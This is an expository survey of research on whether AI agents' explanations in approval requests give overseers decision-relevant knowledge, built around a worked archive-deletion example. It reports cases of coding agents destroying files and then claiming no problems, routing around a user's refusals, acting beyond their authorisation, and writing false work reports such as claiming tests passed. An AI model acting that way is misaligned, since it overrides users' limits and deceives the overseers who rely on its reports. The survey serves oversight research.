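# Measuring whether an explanation gives an overseer the knowledge a decision needs

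## When an AI asks its overseer to decide

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and revises its plan as results come in. When the agent is unsure whether to take a step, it can ask a person to decide. This request is called a *deference query*, and the person who must answer it is the *overseer*. In some experiments, the overseer is a weaker AI model.

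The agent usually knows far more about the situation than the overseer. It may have gone through hundreds of files, while the overseer has a general idea of the task and perhaps a minute to spare. So the agent explains the situation. Asking overseers whether the explanation was clear doesn't show whether it worked, because a person can follow every sentence and still approve the wrong thing.

An overseer who is asked to decide can respond in four ways: approve the action, refuse it, take over and choose or perform the action personally, or ask for more information first. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and then surveyed 115. One interviewee responded to deletion requests by asking for more information ("why do you want to delete this?") and, if the reason held up, preferred to take over and do the deleting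 by hand. Refusal was the least clear response. The same interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which eventually stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the limits behind the refusals. A refusal may apply to one command or to a whole way of doing the job, and most prompts don't let the overseer specify which.

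Only some uncertainties call for a question to the overseer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes gaps in knowledge that an agent can fill through its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. An agent that stopped to ask about every uncertainty would lose most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows formally why it matters who knows what. In this model, an AI can act at once or wait for a human who may switch it off, and both want the same outcome. Always waiting can be optimal if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, and never waiting can be optimal if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's. Most real queries fall between these cases, because the AI knows what is in the files and the overseer knows what the organisation wants. An explanation is one way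 to combine the two kinds of knowledge.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a precise rule for when to ask. The paper defines an idealised agent that learns from rewards and calls its overseer the *mentor*. The mentor is a human, or a policy already known to be safe, and chooses the action whenever the agent asks. At each step the agent does the following.

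1. It holds a large stock of world-models. Each is a hypothesis about which observations and rewards will follow an action, given everything that has happened so far. The agent assigns each one a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a fixed share β of the total, say 95%.
3. For every possible plan, it works out the expected future reward under each of the models it kept, and takes the lowest figure as the plan's value. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest. Call that figure *Y*.
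4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. Call this *X*. It also draws a positive random number *Z*.
5. If *X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* = 0, the mentor chooses. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

All values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that *Z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, which is Cohen and Hutter's example of a suitable distribution. If the sampled mentor would earn 0.8 and the agent's worst case is 0.5, the agent defers whenever *Z* is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. With a worst case of 0.2, it defers 30% of the time, and with a worst case of 0.8 or more, it never defers. Under the separate clause for *Y* = 0, the agent always defers if every available plan earns 0 in at least one credible world-model.

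Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy is at least about as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of a query falls towards zero. They also prove that, for any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of a legally protected record, the probability that the agent will never be the first to cause it approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The proof uses a world-model that matches reality exactly until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever after. Until the event happens, no experience can count against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and assigns a worst-case value of zero to any plan that would cause the event.

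These results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the true mentor. They hold in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level. Running the agent is feasible only with a very simple class of world-models.

"The mentor" is the important term in the guarantee for the study of explanations. Formally, a mentor is a policy, which is a rule that maps the entire history of actions, observations and rewards to a choice of action. A real overseer sees a summary of that history, often a single line. The theorems still hold for such an overseer, because a rule that ignores nearly all of the history is still a policy. But the overseer will choose worse than someone who had taken in the whole history, and the agent then only has to match those worse choices to meet the guarantee.

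The agent may do better than that standard. In one toy case, the mentor flips a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and ½ for tails, and Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent comes to pick heads more than half the time. The general result doesn't establish how much better than a weak mentor the agent will do, though. The rule also leads the agent to ask a weak mentor less often, except where *Y* is zero, because its samples of *X* fall as it learns that the mentor's choices earn little.

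The safety result is even more vulnerable to an uninformed mentor, because it makes an exception for whatever the mentor does. If such a mentor deletes the protected record, no theorem has failed, but the deletion now has a precedent, so the result no longer covers the agent doing the same.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. Their agent considers it possible that it will receive a very large negative reward, although real rewards never fall below zero, and it yields to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops to a fixed threshold. It also yields at random times, less and less often, to learn from its mentors. They prove a rate at which the agent becomes competitive with the best of several mentors, which the 2020 paper could not do. The agent still depends on its mentors, and the design also holds it back from new outcomes beyond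 their abilities, including good ones. Because a capable mentor may be too costly or impractical at scale, Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, instead studies an agent that abstains when a situation looks unfamiliar.

Theory and practice also differ in what the overseer has to know. The mentor in these papers chooses an action, which, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, requires knowing only one safe thing to do. Most deployed systems instead have the overseer approve or reject an action the agent has already picked. To decide well, the overseer has to recognise whether that particular action is harmful. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that the mentor would never have stumbled into alone. Judging a proposed action therefore takes more knowledge than choosing one, and the explanation has to supply the extra knowledge.

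### Approval prompts in coding agents

The most common deference query today is the approval prompt of a coding agent, which writes and runs software on a user's machine. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, it shows the user the proposed action and waits for approval. Developers also review the code that the agent produces, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of an action may never appear in that code. For example, the code doesn't show that the agent deleted a folder or leaked a password, so the prompt may be the only point at which a person can stop the damage.

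*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. It excludes cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack the agent, and 83 describe a flaw without demonstrated impact. Among the cases with enough information to judge recovery, 40% were unrecoverable.

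User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent was running with automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session (approval fatigue). In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and a few reports fall under both headings. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that Codex showed after a user asked it to replace one word with another in a file. The prompt contains a dense line of shell script that checks for the file, edits it in place and searches for both words. It also includes an option to turn off future prompts for that editing command, but no description of the actual effect, which is to change one word in one file. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

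These reports show that an overseer can read a prompt, understand its literal meaning, and still not know what the command will do, which is the one thing the decision depends on. The counts do not measure how often prompts mislead people, because users post about disasters and hardly anyone writes up a prompt that they understood and rightly refused.

Sometimes the agent also lacks the knowledge the overseer needs. In 68% of the cases where the reports record the agent's reaction to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. An agent cannot explain what it has missed, and a test that treats the agent's account as the full truth will not detect the omission.

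People vary widely in how they handle prompts. Among the survey respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The 97% is hard to interpret alone because most of the commands are probably harmless. The contrast with plans suggests that people object more often when they can see what the agent is trying to achieve, though plans also leave more room for differences of taste.

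Companies are now removing many of these prompts. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced most of them by default in new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. People therefore get fewer questions, as in the theory, where queries become rare as the agent learns. The questions that remain are more likely to concern something risky or unusual, so a good explanation matters more for each one.

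### The archive

A small example makes the tests easier to compare. An agent clearing a company's storage asks to delete an old archive. Given what the overseer knows, there is a 20% chance that the law requires the company to keep it. The payoffs are as follows.

| Overseer's answer | The law does not require the archive (80%) | The law requires the archive (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +10 | −100 |
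| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Approving has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 and refusing has a value of 0, so an overseer who learns nothing more should refuse. Such caution is common in practice. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files than other permissions, and 23.4% said they would never grant it.

Refusing is the right answer on the available information, but four times out of five it means giving up a gain of 10. The overseer lacks one fact, whether the law requires the archive, and one can calculate the value of that fact in the same units as the payoffs. A prompt that shows only the delete command and the folder's name leaves the chance that the law requires the archive at 20%, so the right answer is still to refuse. The example also shows how weak the standard in Cohen and Hutter's guarantee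 is, because a mentor who refuses every such request earns 0 from all of them, and an agent can match that mentor by earning 0.

Five tests can evaluate an explanation that the AI adds to its request. The first checks whether the overseer can predict what the AI will do, either on a given input or after a change to a case they have already seen explained. The second mixes requests that deserve approval with requests that deserve refusal, and counts how many of each the overseer approves. The third compares the overseer's answer with the one they would have given with all the relevant information, or with the best available stand-in for it. The fourth measures the overseer's payoff gain from the explanation as a share of the gain possible with full information. The fifth compares overseers' confidence in their answers with how often they are right.

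## What counts as decision-relevant knowledge

A fact is *decision-relevant* if learning it could change which answer is best. In the archive example, the overseer starts with a 20% chance that the law requires the archive, and approving becomes the better answer if that chance falls below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Learning the archive's file format wouldn't change the overseer's estimate, so an explanation can omit it. A fact can also matter by changing the payoffs. If the company could restore the archive from a backup, the loss from a mistaken deletion would be far less than 100.

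A fact can be informative without being decision-relevant. Suppose half of all legally protected archives carry a retention label, and no other archives do. Finding a label would raise the chance that an archive is protected to 100%, and finding none would lower it to 11%, but the overseer should refuse either way. Now suppose a separate register independently lists half of the protected archives. An archive with no label and no entry has only a 6% chance of being protected, so the overseer should approve. Two facts that wouldn't change the decision on their own can change it together, so nobody can judge the relevance of an explanation's facts one sentence at a time.

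Relevance also depends on which answers the overseer can give and what they already know. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, therefore start any evaluation of an explanation by listing the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the payoff of each action in each state, and the probability of each state.

### World, reliability and authorisation

Whether the law requires the archive is a fact about the world. An overseer who knows nothing about archives can also decide well by knowing how reliable the AI is on this kind of case. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes between learning from an AI, which improves a person's own judgement, and learning about an AI, which helps the person weigh its advice. In its experiment, 288 people predicted house prices with a model's help. Transparent models, particularly sparse ones, improved the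 predictions people later made alone. Black-box models and more complex transparent ones helped people learn about the AI. An explanation that conveys one kind of knowledge well may convey the other badly.

The overseer also has to know what they have authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions without her permission. She has lost nothing important. In 6,864 test runs, agents overstepped their authorisation 19.2% of the time. On matched tasks, they did so about as often when the overstep caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), so a check for harm alone would miss many oversteps.

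Approving a request expands what the agent may do, and the overseer needs to know by how much. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. If the agent had asked to "use the forum", the user could have fully understood the error without knowing that approval would also allow posting.

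### Transfer as a causal contrast

*Transfer* is the difference an explanation makes to the overseer's decision-relevant knowledge. Measuring it means comparing how well overseers answer with the explanation to how well they would have answered without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person on the same request. Asking one overseer before and after the explanation comes close, but the second answer also benefits from a second look. Randomly assigning overseers to get the explanation or not avoids this problem but yields only an average for each group.

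Guo and colleagues define the *behavioural value* of an explanation as the average payoff of people who see the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation, minus the average payoff of people who see only the case and the recommendation. Both groups have to see the recommendation, because otherwise the difference would include whatever people gain by copying the AI. An approval prompt recommends an action by proposing it, so the comparison group should see the prompt without the explanation.

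Whether an explanation counts as useful can depend on what it is compared with. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) uses "transfer" in a different sense, to mean what people who have checked claims with an AI can later do alone on new claims. An overseer answering one request doesn't need a lasting skill, but Trattner's point about comparisons still applies. Practice with an AI may be better than no practice but worse than practice without one. Similarly, an overseer may learn more from an explanation than from a bare prompt, but less than from spending a minute looking through the folder.

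A placebo is another useful comparison. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that weighed most in a model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting ten words at random raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights contain no information about how the model reached its prediction, so much of the gain from the real highlights may not have come from the information in them.

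An overseer can feel informed by an explanation, or recall what it said, and still lack the knowledge the decision needs. For example, an overseer may remember that "the company must keep all class C records" and have no idea whether the archive contains any. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides successful monitoring into three steps: the information is available, the overseer detects it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. An overseer who misinterprets the information can still pass a recall test.

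### Persuasion

An explanation that transfers knowledge should make people follow the AI more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong, whereas one that only builds trust makes them follow it more often in both cases. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested 320 people who had to guess whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. People did follow the AI more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and an exploratory analysis suggests that wrong predictions accounted for much of the increase. Measuring only how often people accepted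 the advice would therefore have made the neutral explanation look successful.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz with two options per question while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The model was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when the model argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

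True arguments had some advantage over false ones. On balance, they corrected about two fifths of the errors people made alone, while false arguments turned about a fifth of the right answers wrong. Still, many quiz takers could not tell true arguments from false ones, and what they gained from the AI depended on which side it had been assigned.

### Hard cases

Suppose the agent writes that the archive duplicates another one that the company is keeping. The claim is false, but the overseer believes it and approves the request. The law happens not to require the archive, so the overseer earns 10 by luck. A test with a single request would show a gain. Over many requests, some of them for protected archives, the same false claim would also lead to approvals that lose 100 each.

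A falsehood about the agent's own reasoning matters for some decisions and not others. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that people often solve a problem by intuition and construct the justification afterwards. The justification misdescribes how they found the answer but may still let someone else check that the answer is right, which is enough for a question about the archive. An overseer who wants to know how far to trust the agent next time needs more, because the justification describes a process the agent didn't use.

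Even when everything in an explanation is true, the overseer may approve because it is fluent and confidently worded. To detect this, a tester can write an equally fluent explanation for an archive that the law does protect. If the overseer approves that one too, the first approval did not depend on the true facts. Liu and colleagues found that words expressing total certainty, such as "completely", accounted for part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders, although they warn that such words may stand in for other features of the text.

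An explanation can also be true but omit the one fact that matters. Suppose an agent proposes deleting an archive and explains that nobody has opened it for six years and the project has closed. If the agent has also seen an auditor's letter asking the company to keep the files and doesn't mention it, an overseer who fully understands the explanation may wrongly approve the deletion, whereas one who read nothing would have refused. The first overseer would answer every comprehension question about the text correctly, so the questions have to come from the facts of the case.

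Finally, the overseer may learn only that the AI is usually right. If 95% of its deletion requests are safe, approving is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so the overseer should approve. Knowing the AI's reliability is therefore relevant to the decision, but the overseer knows nothing more about this archive and will approve the unsafe 5% along with the rest. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), clicking "approve" on every decision without genuine judgement does not make a person an overseer. The 95% figure may also be too high for these requests if it comes from all of the AI's work, because an AI that asks only when it is unsure sends the overseer its harder cases.

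### Does an explanation have to be checkable?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's recommendation. They define success as *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They list 29 combinations of study and task. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and there was complementary performance in all five. There was complementary performance in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the studies already knowing the results, so this pattern supports their theory less than a successful prediction would.

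In their main example, an AI says whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds. This check can only confirm that a route exists, because a drawn route that runs through a wall doesn't rule out another one.

The archive has the same asymmetry. Before approving, the overseer needs to know that no law requires the archive, and no single document can prove that, although a single regulation could prove the opposite. An agent can make checking easier by listing the rules it looked at and linking to them, but the overseer still has to judge whether the list is complete.

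Most explanations in the studies showed which features of the case had influenced the AI. Fok and Weld give two reasons why these seldom help. The AI can be wrong for a believable reason, so the explanation falsely reassures people. It can also be right for a bad reason, so people either reject a correct answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

They also distinguish two ways of judging whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out to be right or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. Oddly, this means that if two loan applications are identical and only one borrower defaults, accepting the same advice on both was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice when they could expect the AI to do better than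 they would, whatever the outcome.

The strategy standard suits deference queries better, but it needs to be adjusted to compare expected payoffs. Fok and Weld describe the best strategy as relying on whoever is most likely to be right, which works when all mistakes are equally bad. If 90% of the agent's deletion requests are safe, the agent is very likely to be right about this archive, yet approving has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, while refusing has a payoff of 0.

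Guo and colleagues reject verifiability as a general requirement for explanations. They prove that a perfectly rational person who already has the case and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things. Real people can gain, because they don't extract everything their information contains. An explanation may help them use, or "unlock", what they already have without proving anything about the answer. For example, a note that the AI has a poor record could lead people to rely more on their own knowledge.

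The two sides partly disagree about what counts as success. Fok and Weld count a deceptive-review task with highlighted words as a failure because people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. By Guo and colleagues' measure, highlighting in the same kind of task was worth 10 points because people did better than they would have without it. Transfer likewise compares how people do with an explanation and without one. Fok and Weld's standard, complementary performance, is relevant to whether to involve an overseer at all.

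The best kind of explanation for an overseer depends on who holds the missing fact. If the agent mentions that the archive belongs to the harbour project, the overseer may remember that a former partner is suing over it, which the agent never knew. But an explanation can't prompt an overseer who hasn't seen the files to recall what is in them. Guo and colleagues note that people with no prior information about how cases, predictions and outcomes go together benefit only if the explanation directly conveys information about the state of the world. An overseer in that position has to check what the agent reports or take it on trust.

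### Whether the report is true

Trusting an agent's own report of its work is risky. For 5,851 real sessions with coding agents, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the plan the agent stated, the log of actions that the surrounding software recorded automatically, and the agent's final report. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Given only the report, a language model could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to recover only the types of action, such as reading a file or running a command.

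When agents followed their plans, their reports matched the logs well. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan it had abandoned. An overseer who approved the plan could therefore read the report as confirmation that the agent had carried it out. Some claims had no basis in the log. For example, one agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests.

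Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a language model to check whether the log supported each claim, but they drew no conclusions from its results because it accepted too many claims. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, while a human coder accepted 36%. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also built an automatic detector that agreed closely with the human labels, so checking reports at scale may be feasible when a full log exists.

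These reports describe finished work, and a deference query usually comes before the action, but the query often rests on the same kind of claim, such as "I have checked that nothing else uses this folder". In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent said that its edit ensured certain database tables would exist before other parts of the program needed them. The agent had made the edit, but the code it relied on discarded every instruction for creating the tables, and the user ran into the same errors. A reader could have understood the agent's sentence perfectly and learned something false. That reader would have received full marks on a transfer test that took its correct answers from the agent's report, so the answers have to come from the log, the files or a fresh check of the result.

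## Testing whether the overseer can predict the AI

An overseer who understands how an AI makes its choices should be able to predict them. Researchers call a model *simulatable* when people can do this, and they test for it in two main ways. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts what the AI will output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input with the AI's output and explanation, then predicts what the AI would output if the input changed.

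Suppose an agent proposes deleting the archive and explains that nobody has opened it for six years. In a forward test, a tester could show the overseer a different folder and ask whether the agent will propose deleting that too. In a counterfactual test, the tester would ask whether the agent would still propose deleting the archive if somebody had opened it last week. In both tests the right answer is whatever the agent does, so the tester can find it by running the agent, without establishing what the law requires. The tests therefore take little effort, but they measure what the overseer has learned about the AI, which may not help with a decision about the archive.

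### Predicting before and after an explanation

The simplest forward test gives people an explanation of the output they have to predict, and many explanations reveal that output. LIME, for example, approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple weighted sum. Its explanations include the output that the sum predicts, so a person can copy the answer without understanding the model.

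Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of cases to people and testing them on another. Their forward test has four steps.

1. The participant studies 16 cases with the correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. The participant predicts the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the first set.
3. The participant studies the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
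4. The participant predicts the model's outputs on the same new cases again.

The score is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. In the counterfactual version, the participant sees each case, its correct label, the model's output and an edited copy of the case, then predicts the model's output for the copy. The second round repeats the same items and adds explanations of the original outputs.

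Using the same items in both rounds prevents an easier second batch from looking like a gain. Participants also had to answer every item. If they could skip some, a narrow explanation would look good because people would answer only the few items it covered.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the items so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. One of their models predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and was right about 83% of the time. On unbalanced data, a participant who ignored the model and worked out the true answer could match the model's output on about 83% of the records. On 32 balanced records, that participant would match it on only 16. A participant who correctly predicts the model's output on 20 of the 32 records before seeing explanations and on 23 afterward goes from 62.5% to 71.9%, a gain of 9.4 points.

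No group went through both rounds without explanations, so the second look may account for part of any gain.

The human results from 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern small classifiers of film reviews and census records. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the census data, and a method that showed a similar known example raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests. No other method clearly helped with either kind of data or in either kind of test. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects. Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but their ratings didn't predict whether they would answer correctly.

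One of the film reviews shows when an explanation can help people predict the model's output on an edited review. The model classed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited copy replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny" and "moment", which the LIME explanation had listed as the words pushing the model towards a positive output. Before the explanations, three of six responses correctly predicted that the output would stay positive, and afterwards five of six did.

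In the other review, the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words, and the model's output switched from positive to negative. A method called Anchor had explained the original positive output with a single rule, that the review contained "bittersweet". That rule doesn't apply to the edited review, so participants who saw it still had to guess. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions were correct after participants saw the explanations.

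### Counting only what the explanation implies

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, set such cases aside. In their test, a language model answers a question and explains its answer. Other models then write follow-up questions to which the explanation might apply. For each one, a reader decides which answer the explanation implies, using common sense to fill any gaps. If it implies no answer, the question is *unsimulatable* and drops out. *Simulation precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's actual answer:

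precision = matching answers ÷ questions for which the explanation implies an answer

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader should infer that the model would also say penguins can fly. If it says they can't, that counts as a mismatch, even though the answer is correct. A question about bats is excluded because the explanation covers only birds. Suppose four of ten follow-up questions are excluded, and the model's answers match the reader's inferences on five of the other six. Precision is then 5/6, or 83%.

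An explanation can be true and still lead an overseer to mispredict the AI. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

On yes/no questions that required several facts, precision measured with human readers was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, depending on whether the model explained itself before or after answering. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision. Chen and colleagues also made models defend the answer they had rejected, to check that the measure could detect bad explanations, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

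Because precision excludes questions whose answers the explanation doesn't imply, a vague explanation may have perfect precision while answering very few questions. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure *generality*, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions that remain. High generality means that the explanation covers a varied set of questions, but an overseer may still need the answer to an excluded one. In their main experiment, about 41% of the follow-up questions were excluded.

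Precision also lacks a comparison with readers who get no explanation. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had answered yes about bacon might guess that it would answer yes about pork belly too. A precision of 80% therefore doesn't measure how much the explanation contributed.

### How much explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, restore that comparison and adjust for how much room there was to improve:

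normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%. A negative figure means the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, the model judged whether patients had heart disease, and the two patients in each pair differed in at most two features. Five other models tried to predict the tested model's answers. Seeing its explanations raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

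The average includes some serious failures. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, although the numbers were still equal.

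Most of the benefit also didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain fell from 36% to 32%, and the drops for the other families were smaller. The difference suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

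People gained much less in the experiment reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more right answers in 700. That gain could be chance, although Hong and Roth count it as an improvement. Meanwhile, the volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

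Some participants' comments show how an explanation could mislead them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would describe police work as dangerous. The comparison seemed relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer.

The kind of follow-up question affected accuracy far more than the explanations did. When the follow-up changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time even without an explanation. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right 36% of the time, worse than a coin flip, and explanations raised this only to 40%. A tester can therefore make people look good or bad at predicting an AI just by choosing different follow-up questions. For a deference query, it makes sense to test changes that could plausibly occur in the next request, such as a different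 owner or a more recent date.

The same study also used two language models as predictors. Explanations improved the weaker model's predictions by about 31 points and the stronger model's by only about 15, because the stronger model already predicted well without them.

### Which explanations help

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares a model's own explanations with *feature attributions*, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced its output. The paper computes these attributions by changing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the original answer. The table shows how many percentage points more often the prediction exactly matched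 the model's answer when GPT-5-mini had the explanation, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation of the original answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
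| The most influential evidence, in another model's words | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Fluent wording did not make the explanations more helpful here. A stiff template containing a whole sentence from the passage helped far more than a smooth paraphrase of the evidence, and single words without their context did not help. The large advantage of step-by-step reasoning over justifications given after the answer may be specific to this task, since Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two, and neither did Hong and Roth in their experiment with GPT-4.

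Much of the information in the reasoning was about the passage. When GPT-5-mini read Llama's reasoning, its predictions improved by 24 points for Llama and by an average of 18 points for the other two models. In one example, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. The passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. After reading the model's reasoning, which included this fact, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

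That observation would help someone predict how any competent reader of the passage would respond. An overseer might find it useful, since decisions often depend on facts about the case. But a simulation score doesn't distinguish facts about the case from facts about the AI. To find out which kind an explanation conveyed, a tester has to check whether it also improves predictions of other models.

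### Predicting the effects of real edits

Most questions in these studies are short and come with a fixed set of answers or a passage to draw on. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built CHIVE, a system that searches ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour and tests what caused it. CHIVE establishes the right answers by editing the prompt and comparing how often the behaviour occurs before and after the edit.

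In one conversation, Google's model Gemma 3 27B described animation code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, although the code returns values from 2 to 11. CHIVE sampled 30 responses to the same prompt, and 26 contained the error. To test whether the parameter names caused it, an investigating model renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", changed nothing else and sampled 30 new responses. Only one contained the error.

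A predictor then sees the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. CHIVE labels the claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if it changed it by 15 points or less. It discards claims about edits that fall in between, where chance could easily change the label. The false claims come from edits that the investigator thought worth testing, so they also look plausible.

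Repeated sampling matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a tester takes one response before an edit and one after, the difference may be random. Mayne and colleagues took a single response per case, and they estimate that this randomness would have limited even a perfect predictor of one of their models to a normalised gain of 78%. CHIVE's labels are also independent of the investigator's theory about the cause, but they rely on another language model to decide whether each response shows the behaviour.

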